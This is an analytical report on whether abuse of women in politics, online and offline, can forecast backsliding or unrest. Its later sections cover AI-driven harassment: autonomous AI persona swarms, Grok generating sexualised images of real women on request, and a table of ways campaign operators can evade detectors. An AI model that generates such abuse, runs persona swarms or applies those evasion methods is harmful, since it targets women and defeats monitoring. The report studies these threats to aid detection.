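After a sharp rise in attacks on women in politics, backsliding is almost four times as likely as the base rate (6.7 percent compared with 1.8 percent). But using these rises as a warning produces 84 false alarms and misses 10 of the 16 episodes. Even if attacks had risen sharply before all 16, as advocates' account of how backsliding begins would suggest, precision would be only 16 percent with the same number of false alarms.

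To test whether attacks on women in politics come before restrictions on the media and civil society, a researcher should compare the dates when each began. For each episode of backsliding, the researcher would find the first month in which attacks on women exceeded the country's own past level by a set margin, after adjusting for elections and the number of women in office. The researcher would then date the government's first restrictions on the media and on civil society groups, and count how often the attacks came first. Repeating this for attacks on men in politics would show whether any early warning is specific to attacks on women or comes from violence against politicians in general.

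A test for false alarms would include every democracy, even those that did not backslide. The baseline model would use V-Forecast's predictors plus any restrictions on media and civil society known by the forecast date. A second model would add attacks on women in politics. The researcher would allow both models the same number of alarms and score them on later years.

Africa is the best place to start, because ACLED's records there are the longest. Sato and colleagues' list has nine African episodes that began after 1997, two in Mali and one each in Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Lesotho, Malawi, Niger and Zambia. A researcher could read the record of each episode to see whether attacks on women usually came before the restrictions, but nine cases are too few to measure a modest gain in AUPRC. Several of the nine ended in coups, and soldiers who seize power may have had no reason to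 drive women out of politics beforehand.

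## Online abuse of women as a signal of offline violence

Counts of physical attacks on women in politics miss attacks that journalists do not report. Online abuse is easier to observe because anyone can read a public threat the day someone posts it, and software can count thousands at a time. By contrast, researchers waited years for data on sexual violence by armed groups. The title of *Women journalists receive abuse "within seconds" from posting online* (2023) suggests that online abuse can appear almost immediately after a woman journalist posts.

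An online abuse signal is a measured rise in abusive or threatening messages aimed at women or at a particular woman. It might help predict an imminent attack on the woman who receives the messages or, a much larger claim, an imminent increase in political violence in her country. The most developed early-warning work is designed only to protect individual women.

### An early-warning system for women journalists

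The International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) is building an early-warning system with the University of Sheffield, with funding from the British foreign ministry. Julie Posetti leads the project, and Diana Maynard and Kalina Bontcheva lead the technical work at Sheffield. *Monitoring Online Abuse*, a page by Sheffield's Centre for Freedom of the Media (CFOM), describes a dashboard that "can predict serious danger of escalation", for instance to offline abuse. Maynard (2023), in *Towards an Early Warning System for Online and Offline Violence*, is more careful and calls prediction the "ultimate aim". The dashboard she describes tracks tweets in real time, identifies abuse aimed at particular people, and maps the connections between the accounts behind it.

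The evidence comes from about 18 million social media posts directed at nine women chosen as emblematic cases. They include Maria Ressa in the Philippines, Rana Ayyub in India, Carole Cadwalladr in the UK, and Daphne Caruana Galizia, who was killed by a car bomb in Malta in 2017. The researchers also interviewed targeted women and studied conditions in 15 countries. *Guidelines for monitoring online violence against female journalists* (Posetti, Maynard and Shabbir, October 2023), written for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), lists 15 signs, derived from this work, that online violence may escalate. By November 2024 the team was extending the dashboard with several newsrooms, according to Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site with reporters among the nine women.

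### From a post to an alert

Any system of this kind has to choose accounts and languages, collect posts, classify them, decide what level of abuse is normal, and raise an alert when the level is abnormal. Errors at each step carry over into the next.

#### Choosing accounts and languages

Patterns of abuse differ between countries, so the accounts to monitor differ too. In the Philippines and India, campaigns pick one woman and attack almost everything she posts. In South Africa, attacks more often centre on a news outlet or a subject, according to ICFJ's *The women journalists of South Africa's Daily Maverick* (2024). Someone monitoring only the most famous reporter would probably see most of a campaign in India but miss much of one in South Africa. Abusers also target relatives, colleagues and sources, so monitoring has to include people who never chose a public role.

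Public posts are only part of the abuse. In a 2020 survey that ICFJ ran for UNESCO, 48 percent of women journalists said they had received unwanted private messages. Hale Gönültaş, a Turkish reporter who covered the Islamic State group, received an emailed video of a beheading and then a phone call from a man who threatened to kill her and repeated her address. Tweet counts miss private abuse like this, and a dashboard can include it only if the woman passes it on.

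The choice of languages also matters, because people often insult a woman in one language and threaten her in another. A team that reads only English will mostly find posts by foreigners and the urban middle class.

#### Collecting the posts

Researchers depend on the platforms for data. For *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller (2022) downloaded 484,592 German tweets about refugees while Twitter still let academics search its full archive. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023. The same year, Posetti, Maynard and Shabbir complained that platforms were restricting data, charging for it, and cutting the staff who worked on human rights. European Union law now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks within the EU, so it does not help newsrooms in cities such as Manila or Lagos.

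Internet shutdowns and moderation can both reduce the number of abusive posts. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Global Information Society Watch 2026 Special edition* (2026), a collection of reports on women human rights defenders, lists shutdowns among the common tools of repression. A shutdown would cut the number of abusive posts to zero at what may be the most dangerous moment. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force from January 2018, threatened large platforms with fines of up to 50 million euros if they left hateful posts up, and far-right users' tweets then became less toxic. A forecaster who compared 2017 with 2018 would have had to separate a change in hostility from a change in enforcement.

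#### Classifying abuse

Software that detects abuse usually learns from examples that people have labelled. *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (Delisle, Kalaitzis and Majewski, 2019) describes such a dataset, built from tweets with Amnesty International, mainly to help moderators. A warning system has to identify dangerous posts, which can be very different from the abusive posts that moderators look for. In the German study, "I don't like refugees" and "Refugees are trash", which are hostile but contain no threat, scored 0.41 and 0.8 on Google's toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

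Some of the most frightening messages contain no insult. In 2020 Tanja Milevska, a Macedonian journalist in Brussels, received a message advising her to get on her knees and pray if the lights went out in her entrance hall. Software that looks for abusive words would probably miss it. Coded terms such as "presstitute", or comparisons with witches, are easy to add to a word list, but abusers invent new ones. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) deals with the problem that changing language poses for classifiers.

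Classifiers also tend to be weaker outside English because developers have fewer labelled examples to train them on. In *Violence against women on Twitter in India*, Dehingia, McAuley and colleagues (2023) had to test whether a taxonomy of misogyny suited Indian tweets before measuring how common misogyny was. Uneven accuracy can distort trends as well as totals. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of abuse in English and 40 percent in Tagalog. If 1,000 abusive posts a week switch from English to Tagalog, the count drops from 800 to 400 although the amount of abuse is the same. Newer language models probably narrow the gap, but a monitor needs labelled posts in each language to measure by how much.

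Real threats are also rare among the replies a public figure gets. Suppose 50 of 100,000 replies contain a real threat, and the software finds 45 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. About 4 percent of its roughly 1,045 flags would be real threats. Two or three people could read that many flags in a day for one woman, but not for a thousand women.

#### Setting a baseline

Online abuse of women journalists follows the news. According to Rappler's summary of research on two Daily Maverick journalists, the largest share of the abuse aimed at Ferial Haffajee, 24 percent, came in response to criticism over corruption in two political parties, the ANC and the EFF. Most of the abusive tweets aimed at Pauli van Wyk concerned the collapse of VBS Mutual Bank, which she had investigated. A system that raised an alert at every surge in abuse of van Wyk would mostly be detecting her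 big stories.

Dividing the number of abusive messages by the total number of replies solves part of the problem. If a reporter usually gets 1,000 replies a week, 5 percent of them abusive, and a scoop brings 10,000 replies with the same share, abusive messages rise from 50 to 500 but the rate doesn't change. A monitor probably needs to track both numbers. The rate is a better guide to whether hostility has changed, but the count may be a better guide to the reporter's safety, since many more angry people have now heard of her.

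Online abuse can fall because its targets have been silenced, and the drop can then be mistaken for a return to calm. Rappler notes that the less the Daily Maverick women posted, the less abuse they received, and *Online violence against women in public life threatens democracy* (Michalko 2026) cites a UN Women study in which 41 percent of respondents now censor themselves online. If the baseline updates every week, steady low-level abuse will also gradually become part of it and stop standing out, although Posetti and her co-authors consider such abuse harmful in its own right and a possible sign of escalation.

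#### Raising an alert

The 15 indicators are meant to tell responders which surges matter. They differ in what a monitor needs in order to detect them.

| What the monitor needs | Indicators |
|---|---|
| The text of public posts | Death and rape threats; threats to family; publication of private details such as a home address; misogynistic hate speech; abuse that adds racism, religious bigotry or homophobia |
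| Patterns across many accounts | Large or long-running attacks; hashtags that call for arrest or prosecution; coordinated disinformation; sudden orchestrated pile-ons |
| Knowledge of who is behind the abuse | Involvement of a state or extremists; attackers who are powerful or close by; links to unpunished crimes against journalists; involvement of state, fake or partisan media |
| Reports from the woman or her newsroom | Signs of surveillance; online threats that reappear in physical places |

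Software could produce a first version of the top two rows. The other rows need information from investigators and the woman herself, and some of that information is probably the most valuable. For example, a threat from a man with a criminal record who lives nearby is more serious than the same words from another continent. The last indicator, threats that reappear in physical places, comes too late to warn of the first offline incident, because stalking and abuse in the street are already offline incidents. It could still warn of more serious ones.

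The list was validated through consultations with journalists, editors, civil society groups and governments. Consultation is a sensible way to check that nothing obvious is missing, but it can't show how often an alert would be right. Neither CFOM's page nor Maynard's abstract reports a count of correct alerts, missed attacks and false alarms.

All nine women in the case studies had received multiple rape and death threats, and one, Daphne Caruana Galizia, was murdered, so the threats do not distinguish her from the other eight. In the 2020 survey, a quarter of the 714 women journalists, roughly 180, said they had received threats of death or physical violence. The link between online abuse and offline violence can also be indirect. A public inquiry in Malta connected the online campaign against Caruana Galizia with her killing, but the men who planted the bomb were hired, and monitoring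 the people who insulted her would probably not have led anyone to them.

A proper evaluation would follow women before any of them became famous cases. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 women journalists for a year, and stalkers or attackers target 60 of them offline. If 200 of the women receive death threats, including 24 of the 60, an alert based on threats has a precision of 12 percent, twice the base rate, and a recall of 40 percent. But reporters who cover corruption and organised crime receive more threats and face more physical danger anyway. If selecting 200 women by the subjects they cover also identified 24 of the 60, threats would add information only if they flagged different women.

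### What the surveys can and cannot show

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), a report for UN Women, suggests that online and offline attacks on women in public life are closely connected. It is based on a survey of human rights defenders, activists and journalists, run in five languages between 27 August and 13 November 2025. The analysis uses responses from 641 women from 119 countries.

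| Women journalists and media workers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had met online violence at work | 73% of 714 | 75% of 354 |
| Linked offline abuse, harassment or attacks to online violence | 20% of 596 | 42% of 353 |

The two-point rise in online violence could be due to chance. The rise in offline harm would be far too large to be chance if both samples were random, but neither was. The researchers distributed the questionnaire through trusted networks and asked people to pass it on, and they state that the results are not generalizable. Women who have suffered most may be more likely to answer a survey about violence and to finish it, and only 874 of the 1,588 valid responses covered all the key questions. The 2025 figure may therefore partly reflect who took part, although the same problem affected the 2020 survey.

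"Offline harm" ranges from physical assault and stalking to verbal harassment, and respondents judged for themselves whether it was connected to what they had experienced online. Nobody asked them about the order of the online and offline events in a way that would make it possible to calculate a lead time.

The question's wording is a larger problem for prediction. It covers only offline abuse "in connection with online violence", so a woman who was attacked without any earlier online abuse has to answer no. The survey therefore can't show whether women who receive online abuse are more likely to be attacked than women who don't, which is the minimum a forecaster would want to know. The 2023 guidelines nonetheless cite the 20 percent figure from 2020 as suggesting that online violence "could be a predictor of physical violence". That is possible, but a survey could test it only by asking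 every woman about every attack and its date.

Some surveys find online abuse so common that whether a woman has ever received it is useless as an indicator. Michalko cites a recent study in which every woman politician questioned in Slovakia had experienced online violence. In such cases, only changes in the severity, source or content of the abuse might help.

### Do hostile posts lead to violence?

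Two studies compare online hostility with recorded crime across many places, so they do not rely on victims' own judgement. One covers domestic violence and the other covers attacks on refugees, so neither measures political violence against women. Together they show that evidence that online hostility causes violence can be very different from evidence that it predicts violence.

#### Misogynistic tweets and domestic violence

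In *Misogynistic Tweets Correlate With Violence Against Women* (2021), Blake and colleagues counted misogynistic tweets in more than 400 areas across 47 American states in 2013 and 2014, and compared the counts with domestic and family violence incidents reported to the FBI. Areas with more such tweets had more incidents, even after the researchers accounted for several known predictors of domestic violence.

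Blake and colleagues also used a cross-lagged model to test whether tweets in one year predict violence in the next, controlling for the first year's violence. This is close to a test of added predictive value, because the previous year's violence is the obvious baseline. Tweets did predict the following year's violence, but Blake and colleagues describe the effect as small. The result also rests on a single pair of years, and they did not test the model on later data.

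A University of New South Wales release carried by Medical Xpress (2021) suggested that social media could help police predict where domestic violence is likely to occur. Police already know where it occurred last year, so predictions only slightly better than those records would rarely change where they send officers. Tweets might be more useful in places that keep no such records, but nobody could check the predictions there. *Misogynistic language on Twitter and sexual violence*, an earlier comparison of tweets and rape statistics, has a similar problem. It compares states, which leaves about 50 data points, and it acknowledges that victims seriously under-report rape.

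Neither study shows that tweets cause violence. Men who tweet misogyny and men who beat their partners may live in the same places, because both behaviours come from the same attitudes.

#### Anti-refugee posts and attacks in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the working version of an article published in 2021, went much further in establishing cause. They collected data on 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015 to February 2017. Two-thirds were property damage, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 arsons. They measured hostility by the weekly number of posts containing the word for "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They measured each municipality's exposure by the share of its residents who were active on that page.

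The next test was whether incidents rose more in exposed towns during weeks with many posts. The model gave each town and each week its own baseline, so a town with a lasting neo-Nazi scene, or a week of national outrage, could not produce the result alone. Incidents rose more from quiet weeks to busy ones in towns with more AfD users. When two towns differed by one standard deviation in AfD users, the extra rise in the town with more users equalled about 35 percent of the average rate of attacks.

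Towns with many AfD users might still differ in ways that matter only when refugees are in the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet outages, which kept people off Facebook. In weeks when a town had a severe outage, attacks no longer rose with anti-refugee posts. If people posted only because attacks had happened, an outage would have stopped the posts and left the attacks unchanged.

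The outage result is based on little data. Severe outages affected only 313 combinations of town and week, which would have contained about two attacks at the average rate, so the estimated 70 percent fall depends on one or two attacks that did not happen. When the researchers assigned 313 outages at random 500 times, 97 percent of the results were weaker than the real one, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. A broader definition of outages gave similar results, as did eight nationwide Facebook failures, which fell in weeks with far more incidents.

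Schwarz and colleagues added a separate kind of evidence by studying the 2018 law on hateful posts. After it took effect, anti-refugee incidents fell by about 0.8 percentage points more in towns where the number of AfD followers per resident was one standard deviation higher. Theft and drug offences did not fall in the same way. Together, the studies are good evidence that hostile posts help turn existing hatred into attacks.

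#### Why a cause can be a poor forecast

The same German results would be a poor basis for a warning system. In an average week, an average municipality had about a 1 in 150 chance of an incident. A 35 percent rise makes that about 1 in 110, so about 109 of every 110 alerts for exposed towns in busy weeks would be wrong. The model accounts for only 4.5 percent of the variation in attacks between towns and weeks, and much of that comes from the baselines.

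A forecaster could not use those baselines in full, because nobody knows next week's values in advance. At the national level, weekly posts alone accounted for about 34 percent of the variation in attacks, but the posts and attacks came from the same week, and Müller and Schwarz warn that users may have been reacting to violence. The working paper explains past attacks and does not report how well posts predicted attacks in later weeks.

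On the same Facebook page, posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. Online hostility seems to predict mainly violence against the people it targets. If abuse of women works the same way, it might help forecast attacks on women, but there is much less reason to expect it to forecast a rebellion or a coup.

### Social media data in forecasts of unrest

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) describes a system that forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries from tweets, news, blogs and other open sources. The US intelligence community's research agency funded it. The system began issuing forecasts in November 2012, and a separate team scored them against what followed. It successfully forecast the rise and fall of protests in Brazil in June 2013. This is a stronger test than any in the research on misogynistic posts, because nobody could adjust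 the forecasts after the events.

Protest is unusually well suited to this method because organisers have to tell people where and when to meet, and often do so in public. Müller and Schwarz cite research from Russia in which social media increased protest by making it easier to coordinate. Someone planning to attack a journalist, by contrast, has good reason to keep the date secret, and abusive messages rarely name a time or a place.

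EMBERS does not show whether abuse of women would improve such forecasts. To find out, a researcher could start with a model that uses recent violence, news reports and the election calendar, then add all hostile posts about politics, and finally add abuse aimed at women. The last step tests the gender-based indicator. Kisejjere and Nyamwire found that abuse of women in politics rises and falls with elections in Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire, and abuse of men may well do the same. If so, data on abuse of women would add little to a model that already included general hostility. The comparison requires data on men, which projects about women rarely publish. The 2025 survey included 210 men, but *Tipping point* reports results only for the women.

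### One woman or a whole country

Even a weak signal can be enough to act on when the aim is to protect one person. If a woman receives a death threat that includes her address, it takes little effort to call her, help her lock her accounts and ask the police to assess the sender. This is worthwhile even if no attack would have followed, because the threat itself is harmful and often a crime. Turkish authorities temporarily assigned Gönültaş a protection officer after the call about her reporting. Serbian police arrested a man soon after the journalist Jovana Gligorijević reported a death threat on Instagram. In Estonia, Vilja Kiisler took threats she had collected to the police and, by her account, "nothing happened". For individual women, how well the authorities respond may matter more than how precisely a threat predicts an attack.

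A forecast of a country's instability has to meet a higher standard than a warning about one woman, because false alarms do more harm and records of past violence already predict instability well. Adding up abuse across a country also creates problems that do not arise for one woman, because the total depends on which platforms people use, which languages the software reads well, and how many women are prominent enough to attract attention. *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* (2024), a study of British public figures in sport, politics and journalism, suggests that even the mix of professions among the women counted would change the total.

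Abusers may also live in a different country from the women they target. Jessikka Aro, a Finnish journalist who investigated Russian trolls, received a call from a Ukrainian number in which the caller played the sound of gunfire, and Gönültaş received calls from Raqqa in Syria. A count by the target's country would record these calls as hostility in Finland and Turkey. Some of the abuse of a journalist in exile likewise reflects politics in the country she left.

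At the national level, online abuse is most likely to warn of a government's own plans, if it warns of anything. Hashtags calling for a journalist's arrest are one of the 15 indicators, and when officials or state media spread them, they may be preparing the public for a prosecution. Such hashtags could therefore be an early sign of democratic backsliding. Duterte's campaign against Senator de Lima, for example, came before her arrest. A fairly simple test would be to list every such campaign in a set of countries, including those where the courts stayed independent, and record whether prosecutors charged the woman within a year. A researcher could then do the same for campaigns against men, and check whether either kind gave earlier warning than the government's public statements about the press.

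## AI-generated abuse and what a monitor could still detect

Until recently, somebody had to type every abusive message, so a rise in hostile posts gave a rough idea of how many people were hostile. Generative AI weakens that link because one operator can now produce thousands of different messages, matching fake images, and the accounts that post them.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) describes gendered disinformation as "a warning sign" that democratic principles and institutions are eroding. This claim matters most for AI-enabled destabilization, the use of AI tools to weaken political order by intimidating, deceiving or dividing the public.

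### Fake images, automated text and swarms

An image generator needs only one photograph to make a sexualised fake, and most members of parliament have an official portrait online. Shultz (2026, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*) searched 160 websites that host deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material, about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and national law, women's odds of being linked to it were 33 times men's. Women who had served in a cabinet or led a party were more exposed than other women.

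When Shultz ran the same search on 100 invented names, seven matched real adult performers. The rate among real parliamentarians was only 2.5 percent, so the result depends on how well Shultz screened out people who share a name with a performer. Some hits were pages that placed a politician's biography next to a link to a "nudifying" app. The search ran for five days in July 2026, so it can't show whether exposure was rising in any country.

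Operators can automate text too. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small AI models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages as invented people. The models still do worse in many African languages than in English, but an operator can hire a local speaker to correct the text, or post in a dominant regional or colonial language. Abuse-detection software has the same weakness, so a clumsy campaign in a less common language may still go unnoticed.

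The most worrying possibility is a malicious AI swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight. Such a swarm could harass a politician or journalist with thousands of personas that respond to her replies. She might leave public life before a monitoring team worked out that the personas were artificial.

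According to the 2026 paper, there is no clear evidence yet that anyone runs fully autonomous swarms at scale. The paper describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people direct networks of invented personas. At the third, agents adapt their messages with less supervision, and at the fourth, agents revise the campaign's goals. The paper predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will be the more immediate problem.

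### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

#### Grok and the images on X

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated three million sexualised images of people of all kinds over 11 days. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, counted 12,995 as sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The people shown included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and Kamala Harris, but CCDH did not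 say how many of the images were made without consent, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026).

Individual users made the requests, and CCDH blamed Grok's makers for deploying it without safeguards. The European Commission was still investigating X in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service had mentioned Grok.

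Requests peaked on 2 January 2026 at nearly 200,000 in one day, according to an analysis that Firstpost describes. A monitor counting sexualised images of Swedish politicians would probably have raised an alarm that week, though the cause was an easy-to-use tool on a popular platform and had little to do with Swedish politics.

#### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first woman prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The user's reports described a wider programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese AI models.

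The campaign had little measurable effect. OpenAI's investigators found YouTube videos with single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed meme they found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days. OpenAI thinks its evidence is probably incomplete.

A foreign state's campaign against Takaichi, one of the most prominent women in world politics, focused on immigration, the cost of living, American tariffs and her supposed links to the far right. A monitor looking for sexualised or misogynistic abuse would probably have missed it.

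#### Paid trolls in Kenya

Amnesty International says the Kenyan authorities paid a network of trolls to threaten young people during the anti-government protests of 2024 and 2025. Young women and LGBT+ activists were disproportionately targeted, and the abuse included AI-generated pornographic images, according to the BBC's *Kenyan authorities paid trolls to threaten Gen Z protesters, Amnesty says*. Kenya's interior minister replied that the government does not sanction harassment or violence against any citizen.

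This is the closest of the three cases to what advocates of gender-based early warning describe. But the abuse Amnesty reports happened during the protests, when forecasters would already have known about the unrest from the news. The abuse might still have helped predict what came next, such as arrests or killings of protesters, but testing that would require dates for both the abuse and the violence.

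### What a surge in abuse measures now

Suppose a forecaster watches 1,000 country-months, and unrest follows 20 of them. At first, abuse of women surges only when many people are angry, which happens in 12 of the 20 months before unrest and in 49 of the other 980. Then AI makes abuse campaigns cheap, and operators start causing surges in one month in ten, whether or not unrest is coming.

| | Surges before unrest | Surges in other months | Precision | Recall |
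|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only public anger causes surges | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 20% | 60% |
| Cheap campaigns cause them too | 13 of 20 | 142 of 980 | 8% | 65% |

The public is no angrier than before, but more than nine out of ten alarms are now false. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this, because an operator with a large enough budget can exceed any threshold.

Campaigns might still be informative if operators ran them more often when unrest was near. If eight of the 20 months before unrest contained a campaign, and only 98 of the other 980 did, an alarm based on campaigns alone would have a precision of 7.5 percent, almost four times the base rate of 2 percent. The alarm would measure what an organised group intends to do, which could be valuable, especially if the group is a government preparing to arrest its critics. But a forecaster should not treat a rise in campaigns as a change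 in public mood.

Even before AI, the number of messages was an unreliable guide to their effect. When Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter around the 2016 American election, 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to its content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. AI-written posts also vary widely in reach. OpenAI's investigators found that some comments generated by a Russia-linked operation received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, mainly because some of the posting accounts were already more popular. A monitor that weights each post by its audience would therefore be harder to mislead than one that counts posts.

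Online abuse also reflects only the people who are online. About 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and the 2026 paper on swarms warns that observers may mistake an artificial consensus among internet users for national opinion. Counts of public posts also miss private abuse. Elect Her's *Women politics and AI* describes how an AI-generated pornographic image of Gráinne Seoige, a candidate in Galway West, spread on WhatsApp during Ireland's 2024 general election.

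### Features that could still be informative

If the number of messages is easy to buy, a monitor has to look at how a campaign behaves instead. Each of the features below could reveal an organised operation, but an operator who knows about a feature can adapt to it.

| Feature | What it might reveal | How an operator could avoid or fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, such as many accounts sharing the same links or phrases | One group controls the accounts | Have AI write every message differently |
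| Timing, such as rigid posting schedules or accounts created in the same week | Automation, or a recent launch | Randomise the schedule and buy older accounts |
| Reuse of images | Apparently unconnected accounts have a common source | Generate a new version for each account |
| Choice of targets | Abuse concentrates on women who oppose or investigate one leader | Add decoy targets, or attack allies so that opponents get the blame |
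| Link to an election | Abuse exceeds the level at the previous election | Start months early |
| Reactions from outside the network | Real people are joining in | Use more fake accounts to like and reply |

Real operators don't always take these precautions. Most of the accounts that attacked Takaichi dated from late October 2025. When the campaign changed its hashtag to more natural Japanese, one YouTube channel posted the same video under both versions, which helped investigators connect the two hashtags. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) found that Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation that had targeted regional elections in Germany, had weaknesses that could help people detect it in future elections.

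Some coordinated accounts have started to adapt by changing their posting intervals and imitating the language of genuine communities, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026). The paper proposes treating a sudden change in an account's behaviour as a signal of manipulation. This would help detect old accounts that operators have taken over or repurposed, but would be less useful against personas that have behaved consistently from the start.

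The choice of targets is probably the hardest feature to hide. An operator can disguise who is sending the abuse, but to silence a particular judge or reporter, the abuse has to reach her. Decoys would make the pattern harder to see, and AI makes them easy to produce. A monitor would also have to account for prominence, since Shultz found that senior women are more exposed anyway. It could do this by comparing women of similar rank on different sides of a dispute, and by comparing those women with men in the same posts.

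Monitors need to make the same kind of adjustment for elections. Kisejjere and Nyamwire found that the volume of posts in their sample nearly tripled during Tanzania's 2025 election period. An alarm set to go off whenever volume doubled could go off at almost every election.

### How well detection works

Accuracy in detecting coordinated abuse depends on which accounts researchers use for the test, so there is no single figure for it. In one of the largest recent counts, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X, 96.8 percent of which X had suspended by the time the researchers checked. These were crude accounts that both the researchers and the platform could recognise, and the count would not include a network good enough to fool both.

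Another problem is that most of the activity in the same data was commercial. Political claims made up 0.038 percent of the posts, and the posts that reached furthest outside the network were sexually explicit. A monitor that looked for coordinated sexual content would therefore find far more advertising than campaigns against politicians.

Bot detectors become less accurate when AI runs the accounts. *TeleTwin* (2026), which introduces a simulated Telegram for testing them, describes an earlier experiment, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network that a language model controlled. Software for recognising AI-written text has limited reliability on short posts in several languages, and most online abuse consists of such posts. It also checks one message at a time, so it can't show whether a group is working together.

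Published scores for bot detectors can also be too high, because many benchmarks compare bots with randomly chosen people, most of whom post rarely and are easy to tell apart. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post as often, and testing detectors on later elections and other platforms.

As with threats, precision falls when fake accounts are a small minority. For example, a detector that catches 90 percent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 3 percent of real ones would flag more real accounts than fake ones if fewer than 3 percent of accounts were fake.

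| Accounts tested | Fake accounts caught | Real accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 1,000 fake, 1,000 real | 900 | 30 | 97% |
| Replies to politicians: 1,000 fake, 49,000 real | 900 | 1,470 | 38% |
| The same, but the detector catches half the fakes | 500 | 1,470 | 25% |

Many of the real accounts the detector flagged would probably belong to activists or fans. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, memes and hashtags often lead people to act in step without any plan. People at a women's march who fill a hashtag with similar posts in one afternoon can look much like a botnet.

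### A monitor that could be tested

Nobody appears to have tested whether a monitor of AI-generated or coordinated abuse predicts political violence or democratic backsliding. The detection studies measure whether software finds the accounts, and the 2026 paper on swarms leaves testing their effects to future research. Even a perfect detector would not settle whether such abuse predicts either outcome, since the campaign against Takaichi was real and seems to have changed almost nothing.

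A test should start with an outcome that doesn't depend on the monitor's own data. If the abuse campaign itself counts as instability, the monitor will always look successful. One option is a month in which ACLED records at least ten deaths from political violence in a country that has stayed below that level for the previous six months. A researcher interested in backsliding could instead use an event with an exact date, such as the arrest of an opposition candidate or a nationwide internet shutdown. Forecasts of the two outcomes should have separate scores, because a government that is good at silencing its critics may prevent unrest while it weakens democracy.

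The researcher would then compare three models, each adding to the last, as in the test for online abuse in general. The first would use the usual predictors, the second would add all coordinated campaigns, including the sort Takaichi faced, and the third would add campaigns that target women or use sexualised content. If most of the gain in accuracy came from the second model, governments would have a reason to watch for influence operations but no reason to treat abuse of women as a separate warning sign.

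The detector must stay the same throughout the test. If the team improves it halfway through, the number of detected campaigns will rise even if operators do nothing new. The team could run a newer version alongside the old one and report both counts. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in early December 2026, could distort the counts in the same way as Germany's law on hateful posts.

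The team would set the alarm threshold before the test, as in the test of market headcounts. Publishing it immediately would show operators how much abuse they could send without triggering an alarm, so the team could give it to an independent auditor and publish it when the test ends. The auditor could also run simulated campaigns through the detector in a testbed such as *TeleTwin* to measure how many it misses, since that number is unknown in live data.

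The published results should report every alarm, including the false ones. Suppose a monitor covers 40 countries for a year, or 480 country-months, and 14 of those months have outbreaks. If it catches half of the outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other months, it will give seven correct alarms and about 23 false ones. That record might justify having an analyst read the posts, but not shutting down accounts.

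One year would have too few outbreaks to show whether the gendered data helped. The test would need several years or many more countries, and AI tools would change in the meantime. Probably the most serious objection to the idea is that operators might abandon the behaviour the monitor was built to detect before researchers had enough outbreaks to judge it.

### What monitoring would cost

A monitor has to collect the posts of many people who have done nothing wrong. In the example with 50,000 accounts, it would wrongly label 1,470 real people as part of a campaign. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can be used to discredit individuals. A politician could use the monitor's list to dismiss genuine criticism from women as the work of machines.

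The danger is greater where the government is the likely attacker. If Amnesty is right about Kenya, a state-run monitor there would have reported to the people who paid for the abuse. The Association for Progressive Communications describes governments that use laws, surveillance and censorship against women human rights defenders, and a database of who criticises whom would be useful to those governments. Michalko accepts that there are good reasons to worry about giving states more power to regulate speech, though he also sees democratic risks in weak regulation.

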